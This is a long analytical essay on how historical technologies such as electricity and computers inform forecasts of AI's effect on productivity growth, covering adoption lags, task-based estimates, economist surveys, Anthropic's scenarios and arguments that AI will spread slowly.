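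Kander and colleagues also tested whether Swedish industries that used more electricity got more output from each unit of energy. Part of any such gain is an illusion, because the losses from turning fuel into electricity occur at the power station instead of the factory. Kander and colleagues therefore recalculated the figures as if each industry had burned the fuel for its own electricity. They still found gains, and the effect was strong in machinery and chemicals, which used electricity for many purposes. This is reasonable evidence that electricity did more than replace one source of power with another, though output per unit of energy is a much narrower measure than TFP.

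In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that the number of uses a technology has is a poor guide to its importance. The cotton gin had only one purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly matters. Field also asked whether the histories of steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to be treated as one kind of thing.

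Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes, which rules out the pen. They accept that the category has blurred edges, but say the same is true of monopoly and oligopoly, which economists still find useful. They also object to definitions that require a large effect on the economy, because economists who use them can't then ask whether general-purpose technologies usually have large effects.

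This is a good defence of the category, but it makes the category much less useful for forecasting. If a technology needs only many uses, steady improvement and a stream of further inventions to qualify, we can't infer from its membership how large its economic gains will be or how long they will take. Bekar and colleagues point out that only an early group of economic models predicted a slowdown and then a surge after each general-purpose technology, and that theorists had designed them to do so. In a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey, new general-purpose technologies sustain growth, but their arrival isn't consistently connected with faster productivity growth. Several are usually at different stages at once, and their effects tend to cancel out.

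Even a single technology can have very different effects in different places. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely between countries. The American surge of the 1920s, the usual benchmark for electricity's effects, is only one of these five cases.

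### Where to start the clock

Forecasters who accept the category still have to decide when each technology began. The calculation is simple:

$$\text{forecast year} = \text{start of AI} + (\text{year productivity rose} - \text{start of the earlier technology})$$

American productivity growth picked up around 1995, 24 years after the first microprocessor (1971) and 14 years after IBM's first personal computer (1981). AI has similar milestones in AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. If AlexNet corresponds to the microprocessor, or ChatGPT to the IBM PC, the same lags imply that productivity growth should pick up around 2036.

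The agreement is a coincidence and does not confirm the result. The microprocessor and the IBM PC came ten years apart, and so did AlexNet and ChatGPT. That is why both calculations add 41 years to 1995, and any other pair of milestones ten years apart would agree just as well.

Electricity gives later dates. Its gains in manufacturing began around 1920, 38 years after Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York (1882) and 24 years after Niagara Falls began supplying Buffalo (1896). Counting 38 years from AlexNet gives 2050, and counting 24 years from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, gives 2043. But nobody can show that AlexNet corresponds to Pearl Street and GPT-2 to Niagara. The table gives every combination of these dates, along with the first commercial computers and the first mass-market personal computers of 1977, the starting point used in *AI and the Two Margins of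 Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

| Start of the earlier technology | Delay in years | Counted from AlexNet, 2012 | Counted from GPT-2, 2019 | Counted from ChatGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial computers, 1951 | 44 | 2056 | 2063 | 2066 |
| Pearl Street, 1882 | 38 | 2050 | 2057 | 2060 |
| Niagara, 1896 | 24 | 2036 | 2043 | 2046 |
| Microprocessor, 1971 | 24 | 2036 | 2043 | 2046 |
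| Mass-market personal computers, 1977 | 18 | 2030 | 2037 | 2040 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 14 | 2026 | 2033 | 2036 |

The same two histories can therefore support any forecast from 2026 to 2066. More careful dating won't narrow that range much. Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer clearly wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite point in between at which it became one. Historians also choose their milestones after seeing which ones mattered. Someone who started from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually treated as the founding of AI research, and added the 44 years that computers took would have expected the surge in 2000.

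A forecaster can make the choice of start dates less arbitrary by applying one rule to every technology, rather than picking whichever pair of dates gives the preferred answer. If the rule is to count from the first version that customers could use, the start dates are 1882 for electricity, 1951 for computers and perhaps 2022 for AI, and the forecasts are 2060 based on electricity and 2066 based on computers. Counting from the technical breakthrough is just as reasonable, and gives 2036 if the breakthroughs are the microprocessor and AlexNet.

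The delay also depends on the end date chosen. Computers were already adding to growth well before 1995, so the delay is shorter if it ends when they first contributed to growth rather than when growth first sped up.

### Lags across many technologies

Larger samples avoid some of these problems. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, including ones for transport, communications, health care and steelmaking, in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country.

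They inferred each lag from the way a country's use of the technology grew afterwards. In their model, a technology comes as a stream of improved versions. The first few that a country takes up add a lot to what it can produce, and later ones add less, so use rises steeply at first and then settles down. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, write the curve in a simple form:

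$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the output produced with the technology in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention, $D$ is the adoption lag and $\beta_2 t$ is a steady trend. Suppose $\beta_3$ is 1 and 50 years have passed since the invention. Over the next year, the last term adds about 2.5 percent to output in a country that adopted after 10 years, and about 10 percent in a country that adopted after 40. A steeper curve therefore indicates a later start, even if nobody recorded the first use.

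On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft put the average at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years, so lags of ten years and of eighty were both fairly common. The average is a weak guide to any one technology because differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries for 18 percent.

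The 45-year figure is an average adoption lag, which ends when a country starts to use a technology. It doesn't measure the delay before AI raises productivity, though people sometimes quote it that way. The delays for steam, electricity and computers, by contrast, ended when the technology had its largest effect. The average also includes many poor countries that received technologies long after the leading economies. By this measure, AI has already arrived in most of the world, and its adoption lag was short almost everywhere.

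### The average or the trend

Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The 2008 draft reports that this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, beginning long before computers or modern globalisation. Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average adoption lag is 41 years, but it falls from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000.

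The trend gives a starting estimate of 15 years or less, and the average gives about 40. The trend is the better choice for predicting when a technology arrives, because it has lasted so long and because so much of the variation lies between technologies. But 15 years is probably too low, because a technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a lag of 40 years, and countries that haven't adopted it don't appear in its average.

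How to extend the trend is also unclear. The lag fell by 35 years, or 70 percent. Another fall of 35 years would give a lag of minus 20 years, and another fall of 70 percent would give four or five years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a similar problem with an S-shaped curve that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted to internet use in the early 2000s. He expected use to level off at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it is now about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had said that his figure was only illustrative, but the example shows how misleading a smooth curve fitted to early data can be.

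The speed-up is less clear for depth of use, which matters more for productivity. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that technologies stop following the usual S-shaped curve once depth of use is included. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (2014) measured depth for 25 technologies by how high a country's curve lies, after allowing for when the country started. New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how much the two groups use them has grown. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, though the gap shows signs of narrowing for technologies invented after 2000.

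These studies mostly compare other countries with the United States, so they can't show how long American firms take to get from first use to deep use, the delay that matters for forecasts of American growth. The evidence on that delay is still just electrification, computers and the internet. Whether the delay has been shrinking depends on the starting date chosen for computers, which took longer than electricity if counted from 1951.

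### Which class AI belongs to

A larger sample also can't settle whether AI belongs in it. The New York woman in Kahneman's example about height might also be a dentist, an immigrant from the Netherlands and the mother of a basketball player, and each group has a different average height. Any case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency.

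AI is probably a general-purpose technology. It is also a research tool, and software that people can use over an internet connection they already have. Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The dynamo stands for technologies that lead to many further inventions, and the microscope for tools that improve research. Both can raise productivity growth for longer than the light bulb did. Each comparison fits AI in some respects, so we can't choose between them from the facts about AI today.

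The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of cases with reliable statistics. For AI, that class might be machines that can do most kinds of mental work, but it has no past members. Widening the class adds cases, but they resemble AI less. Researchers can't yet choose a class by how well it has predicted advanced AI, because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks a body of past forecasts whose outcomes are known.

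Fisher and Severini conclude that disagreements about AI's future are really disagreements about the history of technology. That goes too far, because new evidence about what AI can do and how firms use it should also change forecasts. But they are right that experts can't tell from their technical knowledge of AI which part of history to compare it with.

Electricity and computers each took at least 14 years to produce a surge in productivity, whichever starting date in the table one uses, and steam took far longer. None of the standard cases had a large effect on productivity within two or three years of first widespread use, so anyone who expects this of AI needs a specific reason to think AI is different. Lasers are only a partial exception, because they spread without much disruption but didn't visibly raise growth.

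So few technologies can't support a forecast of a particular number of years. Dates such as 2036 or 2050 depend on the choice of milestones, and a forecaster who uses them should give a range of several decades. The trend toward shorter adoption lags is a fairly weak reason to put more weight on the earlier part of that range, because it covers how soon countries start to use a technology, and most of electricity's delay came after factories already had motors.

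## How do forecasters use the historical record for AI?

Most forecasters estimate how much AI will add to annual growth over about the next ten years, rather than naming the year in which it will lift productivity. Some take the figure from an earlier technology and assume that AI will match it. Others estimate how many work tasks AI will make cheaper and by how much, then add up the savings.

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use both past technology waves and a task-based method to estimate AI's effect on productivity growth. They estimate that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year over the coming decade if it repeats the electricity wave of the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it repeats the digital wave of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Their task-based estimate has a median of 0.68 points a year, close to the digital figure.

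This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because their task-based estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, depending on the inputs. The gains from almost any past technology would fall in that range. Their historical estimates also apply the gains from electricity and computers to the next ten years, although those gains came decades after the technologies were introduced. This makes the estimates more optimistic than the record they are based on.

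### From tasks to productivity

Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year comes from a formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving on those tasks}$$

It rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The theorem implies that if a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.1 percent.

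To find the share of tasks, Acemoglu started from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), they had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. On this basis Acemoglu counted about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on only 23 percent of those within ten years, a figure he took from a study of computer vision, Svanberg and colleagues' *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the cost saving, he averaged the results of two experiments, one with professional writers and one with customer service agents, and got 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15 percent. The gain over ten years is then

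$$0.046 \times 0.154 \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percent, which is 0.07 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel's median productivity gain is about 7 percent over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. A larger cost saving can't explain most of that gap. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks without labour and for free, the cost saving would be 57 percent and the productivity gain only 2.6 percent. The rest has to come from AI doing more tasks. At Acemoglu's saving of 15 percent, firms would have to use AI on about 45 percent of tasks to reach 7 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise traces the spread in Aghion and Bunel's results to their assumptions about adoption and about the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate.

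In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made a similar calculation industry by industry. They estimated that AI would contribute 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, and warned that industries with little use for AI could hold down the total. A later OECD estimate, which the Forecasting Research Institute also cites, is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the countries most exposed to AI. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because the later one is for output per worker, which rises with investment as well as with TFP.

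Acemoglu's formula holds AI's abilities fixed, and his inputs describe what language models could do around 2023. His ten-year forecast gives firms time to adopt those models but doesn't allow for better ones. If new models could do twice as many tasks, someone would have to double the task input, and the formula would then give twice the gain. This explains much of the hostility to his estimate among people who expect rapid progress, but they could use the same formula with their own inputs.

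The formula also counts only savings on tasks that people already do, so it misses gains from reorganising the work, which were most of the gains from electric motors in factories. Task-based forecasts may therefore be too low for the distant future, even if they are about right for the first decade. These forecasts are also approximations for small changes. As some tasks become very cheap, the economy may spend a growing share of its income on the tasks that AI can't do, in which case the formula overstates the gain.

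### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists for their forecasts and their reasons. It invited 4,866 economists and AI professionals to complete a survey that took about eight hours, and kept the responses of 121 of the 147 people who finished. Of the 69 economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and only two came from a list of well-known economists. The institute also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

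Everyone forecast growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days.

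The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the institute told respondents that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use. An ability counted only if AI was at least as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario is therefore close to very cheap general cognition, but it also includes robots and requires AI only to match human costs.

The table gives the median forecasts for annual growth in American GDP.

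| Scenario | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2025–29 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the institute compared it with. They were much less certain about the rapid scenario. For 2045–49, the typical economist's range was 1 to 7 percent a year, with a one in ten chance of growth above 7 percent.

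The researchers used a language model to identify common themes in the written reasons, then checked them by hand. The economists' most frequent explanation for modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies had. According to the institute's summary, several also noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. They used how slowly earlier technologies spread and the historical range of growth as base rates. The economists also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back.

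The delay before a new technology raises growth is a good reason for a low forecast for 2025–29 but a poor one for 2045–49. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people by 2030, 15 to 20 years before the later period. Computers took about that long to produce their surge, counting from the IBM PC or the microprocessor, so AI's surge would come at about this time if it followed the same pattern. But the economists' forecast for 2045–49 in this scenario is only one point above their overall forecast. They seem to expect even AI that outperforms people to add about as much as earlier technologies did at their peak.

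In the rapid scenario, these economists' forecasts for GDP growth stayed within the historical range, but their forecasts for productivity growth exceeded the rate during the computer boom. The median economist expected output per hour to grow by 4 percent a year in 2045–49, compared with about 3.1 percent in 1995–2004. They expected GDP to grow more slowly than output per hour, partly because they expected many people to stop working. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 was 55 percent, down from about 62 percent now.

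The economists also expected people to use AI for a fairly small part of their work. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10 percent of work hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and with 24 percent in the rapid scenario. Using the overall forecast of seven more assisted hours in every hundred, and a saving of 15 percent on each, Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP rise of about 1 percent over five years, or 0.2 points a year. The economists' own TFP forecast for 2025–29 is also 0.2 points above the recent rate. They apparently reached the same answer from history as they would have by counting tasks, provided that AI saves no more on each task than it did in the early experiments.

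The survey may have encouraged this caution. Its forecasting page prominently displayed past growth figures, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to argue from what AI might do, such as produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else.

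### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham concluded from the forecasts he collected in October 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters who agreed about how capable AI would become would also mostly agree about growth. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

An example from the institute's paper shows how the test works. Forecaster A thinks rapid AI progress has a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth with it and 2 percent without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth with it and 2.4 percent without it. Weighted by these chances, A's growth forecast is 4.4 percent and B's is 2.8 percent. If B accepted A's 40 percent chance, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 percent. About two thirds of the difference between their forecasts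 comes from disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress, and the rest comes from disagreement about growth with and without it.

The real economists differed from A and B. The institute attributed about 84 percent of the total variation in their GDP forecasts for 2025–29 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent to different growth expectations for the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent to different probabilities for the scenarios. The last share is small because the typical economist expected only about one percentage point more growth under rapid AI than under the alternatives. Raising the probability of rapid AI from 7 to 20 percent, the range that covers the middle half of the economists, therefore adds little more than a tenth of a point to expected growth.

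The method probably exaggerates this result. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expected slow progress and another who expected moderate progress would appear to disagree about economics. But within the rapid scenario alone, different growth forecasts account for 5.6 percent of the total variation, nearly twenty times as much as different probabilities do.

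A more serious problem is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One economist may picture AI that only just outperforms people, while another pictures AI that is thousands of times cheaper. Their growth forecasts would then differ partly because they are imagining different AI. The researchers think this effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the scenarios made the same changes, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

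The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, also supports the institute. Its February 2026 round included many of the same questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, double the figure in the first survey, but still forecast 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29. The forecast for 2045–49 was higher, at 3.0 percent. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

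Cunningham and the institute described different groups. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including those of Acemoglu and Amodei, who have very different AI in mind. The institute surveyed people with fairly moderate views and told them all to assume the same AI. Economists like these mainly disagree about how quickly firms will use AI and what will follow, and earlier technologies are most informative on those questions. Evidence about how firms are using the models they already have will therefore probably change these economists' forecasts more than more capable models will.

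### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built one model of the American economy and ran it with three sets of inputs instead of choosing between the camps. In their results, published in September 2026, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, depending on the inputs. Anthropic, which published the paper, sells AI and has an interest in how important people think AI will be. Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

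The core of the model is Acemoglu's formula with the share of tasks split in two:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here $s_L$ is labour's share of income (60 percent), $m$ is the share of people's work tasks that AI can affect, $d$ is the share of those tasks that people or firms do with AI, and $a$ is the logarithmic productivity gain each time they do. In the paper's middle scenario, called "substantial", the gain by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

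| Values for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect ($m$) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI ($d$) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each ($a$) | 0.30 (35%) | 0.45 (57%) | 0.80 (more than double) |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
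| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario extends present conditions and recent history. The gain per task stays at the level field trials have measured. For every two tasks AI takes over, one new task for people appears, about the rate Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated for 1987–2017. AI does or assists with 4 percent of the economy's tasks, and TFP rises 0.7 percent by 2030, the same gain Acemoglu estimates over ten years.

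Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version of the research for the public, compares this modest scenario to the internet. The comparison understates the record, because growth in the modest scenario is 0.4 points higher in the year to 2030, while the combined contribution of computers and the internet rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points a year in the boom after 1995. AI with a similar impact would fall between the modest and substantial scenarios, though much closer to the modest one. Growth in the substantial scenario is 5.4 percent, above the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

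The formula gives a TFP gain about 20 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it on three times as large a share of them, and the gain on each is 2.7 times as large, which together multiply to about 20. Korinek and colleagues took their figures for $m$, the share of tasks AI can affect, from the range of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The extreme scenario's 50 percent is near the top of that range, so the scenario doesn't depend on AI that can do far more kinds of work than researchers already thought possible. It departs from history mainly in how quickly people use AI and how much they gain from it. The model starts in mid-2026 with people using AI on 10 percent of the tasks it can affect, and in the extreme scenario this share reaches 60 percent in three and a half years.

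The extreme result partly reflects two other assumptions, that almost all AI use replaces workers and that no new tasks appear for people, although new tasks appeared throughout the period Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. Replacing workers moves their tasks to computers and other equipment, so the economy needs 56 percent more capital by 2030 and GDP rises by much more than TFP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is only 21 percent higher if investors respond less readily than the model assumes, and 43 percent higher if they supply as much capital as anyone wants at the current return.

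Growth of 15 percent in this scenario comes from a large one-time gain that arrives within a few years. If people used AI for all mental work with the 2030 gain on each task, the formula would give a total TFP gain of about 30 percent, twice the 2030 level. After that, growth would slow unless the gain per task kept rising or AI spread to physical work. Anthropic reports that reviewers disagreed about which way the model errs. Some thought the extreme case was a thought experiment rather than a real scenario, while others thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

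Forecasts based on the public's answers also depend on the method. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues had a polling company ask 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They put each person's answers into the model, and the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed members of the public past growth figures and asked them directly about future growth, their median forecast was 2.4 percent a year for 2025–29.

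Part of this gap comes from differences between the surveys, which took place at least five months apart and covered slightly different periods. The model also uses the substantial scenario's values for anything people weren't asked about, such as how readily investors supply capital. But the gap also fits Kahneman's distinction between inside and outside views. People who answered Anthropic's questions took the inside view, considering one part of the change at a time, while those who answered the institute's questions started from past growth.

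## Why might AI spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did?

Because there are so few earlier technologies to compare, the assumption that AI will spread as slowly as they did needs an explanation of what would slow it down. The fullest one comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve quickly, because most of the delay comes after a model exists.

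### From a new model to an economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. The table draws on slides for Narayanan's World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, which label the last stage adaptation.

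| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowding into the same popular ideas |
| Products | a code editor with AI built in | trials of whether users get more done | the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps with AI | surveys | learning to use the product, and safety |
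| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | economic statistics | reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

A benchmark score measures only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and lawyers spend their days on other tasks. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, highlights the essay's general claim that the easier a skill is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

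The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers improve a product by watching people use it. Narayanan thinks most tasks are unlike chess, which the program AlphaZero learned to play better than any human in three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because engineers had to try each improvement on real roads before the cars could collect data from harder ones. Some faults appear only in use. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which once crowded into a parking lot and honked at each other in the middle of the night.

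Much of what an employee knows isn't written down where a model could learn it. An AI system can't learn from accounting textbooks that a particular firm's largest customer always pays late and that the owner doesn't want anyone to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will have to learn such things on the job, as people do.

This obstacle is weaker where the job leaves a record. In a large study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average. Novices gained much more, partly because the assistant could quickly pass on good practice that experienced agents had presumably learned over months or years. So for work done through chats, emails or recorded calls, AI could shorten the learning considerably. But the firm still has to give the AI access to the records, some of which are private or contain trade secrets.

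### The sepsis program

Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI used wherever mistakes are dangerous lags decades behind research. According to BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their essay, many systems in use still run on decades-old statistical tools. Their main example is a program from Epic, a hospital records software company, that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

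Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, reports that Epic claimed 76 to 83 percent accuracy for its sepsis detection program, while the first full independent study found 63 percent. A coin toss would score 50 percent on the measure these studies used. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the program did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before any tests or treatment. The program may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

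But the program spread quickly. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* counts 170 hospitals and other providers that had installed it since 2017. It didn't need Food and Drug Administration review, and Ethics Unwrapped reports that Epic paid some hospitals up to $1 million to adopt it. Safety concerns hardly delayed adoption, but the benefits failed to arrive, so the case is better evidence for the gap between a model and a useful product than for a slowdown caused by regulation.

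The program's defenders attribute the difference to how hospitals used it. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* argues that critics overlooked the independent study's limits and the hospitals where the system helped. Duke Hospital built its own program, Sepsis Watch, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits the staff and their expertise, as well as the technology, for its successful introduction. This fits the last stage in the table. Narayanan compares that stage to factory electrification, which brought large gains only after owners redesigned their buildings around the motors.

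Fortune (2025) describes the same problem in offices. Many AI projects stall because firms add AI to an existing process without deciding who is responsible for its mistakes, and leave employees to judge when to trust it. These employees have good reason to use it as little as possible.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed

Narayanan and Kapoor's main concession, in their September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, is that the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast has a real cause. They had previously dismissed it as a bias. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas people got the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster. They think this has probably made AI spread slightly faster. But they say that access isn't the same as use, and that people still have to learn what AI is good for and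 change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically, and use rose dramatically. They treat this as a sign that companies are learning to build better products. It also suggests that some delays that seem to come from people learning slowly are caused by awkward product design, which a company can fix in a single release.

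In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their argument about slow adoption while accepting more about what AI can do. In May, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Writing with three colleagues, they criticised the lack of evidence but still called the project one more sign that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

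Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that improves itself would still face the same external obstacles, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to fail if researchers achieve it. They also call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". They want firms and governments to keep people in control of AI, and they expect this to be good business. A forecaster should separate the recommendation from the prediction, because if firms are less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, AI will spread faster than they expect.

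Slow effects so far are weak support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. An AI system that could eventually replace most office workers would also have small effects while it was still too unreliable to do so. Better evidence would come from industries where AI is already reliable enough to do the work. If firms there still took decades to benefit, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the cause of the delay.

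### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that checking AI's output is a bottleneck that computers largely avoided. Spreadsheets got the arithmetic right even when given a wrong number, and search engines didn't make up sources, though they might return irrelevant pages. AI can write text and code that look right but are wrong, so someone responsible for the result has to check them, which takes much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work the verification tax.

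His argument can be written as a simple sum. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes without AI. With AI, the person spends $g$ minutes asking for a draft and waiting for it, and $c$ minutes checking it. A share $p$ of the drafts are so bad that the person has to do the task by hand after all. The average time is then

$$g + c + pT$$

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, getting a draft from the AI takes 5 minutes ($g$), and 20 percent of drafts are bad ($p$) and must be redone by hand. If checking a draft takes 13 minutes, the task takes 30 minutes on average, half the original time. If checking takes 43 minutes, the average is 60 minutes and AI saves nothing. If the AI improves until drafts arrive instantly and only 2 percent are bad, but checking still takes 13 minutes, the task takes about 14 minutes on average, and no further improvement in the drafts can get it below 13.

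Frey supports this with two experiments. The customer support assistant helped because the questions were standard and anyone could see whether an answer was right. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The results fit his account, but the support workers and programmers also differed in experience and in how well they knew the work, and someone who knows a project thoroughly has less to gain from help with it. The programmers also used tools from early 2025.

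His other example is less convincing. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a bankruptcy filing after opposing lawyers noticed made-up citations in it. Checking whether a case exists is about the easiest check in legal work, and software could do it. The mistake shows that the firm had a poor process, but not that checking takes a long time. A better example would have been checking whether an argument overlooks a relevant case, which takes a lawyer almost as long as doing the research.

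Firms had to check work long before AI. A partner reads a junior lawyer's draft, and an auditor samples a clerk's entries. Very cheap general cognition, as this debate defines it, would be as reliable as a competent person, so its work shouldn't need much more checking than a person's does. Frey's bottleneck therefore applies mainly to the years before AI gets that good. AI would still differ from a person in two ways. A firm can discipline or sue a careless person, and one person's bad habits affect only that person's files, whereas a flaw in a widely used model can affect every file it handles at once.

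Better AI would reduce checking sooner in some jobs than in others. In the example above, checking a draft takes 13 minutes, and redoing a bad one takes an hour. If a missed mistake would take two hours to fix, the firm does better to stop checking once fewer than about 22 percent of drafts are bad. If it would do as much harm as losing a hundred hours of work, the firm should keep checking until only about 0.2 percent are bad. Firms could stop checking marketing copy years before they stop checking surgery schedules or court filings.

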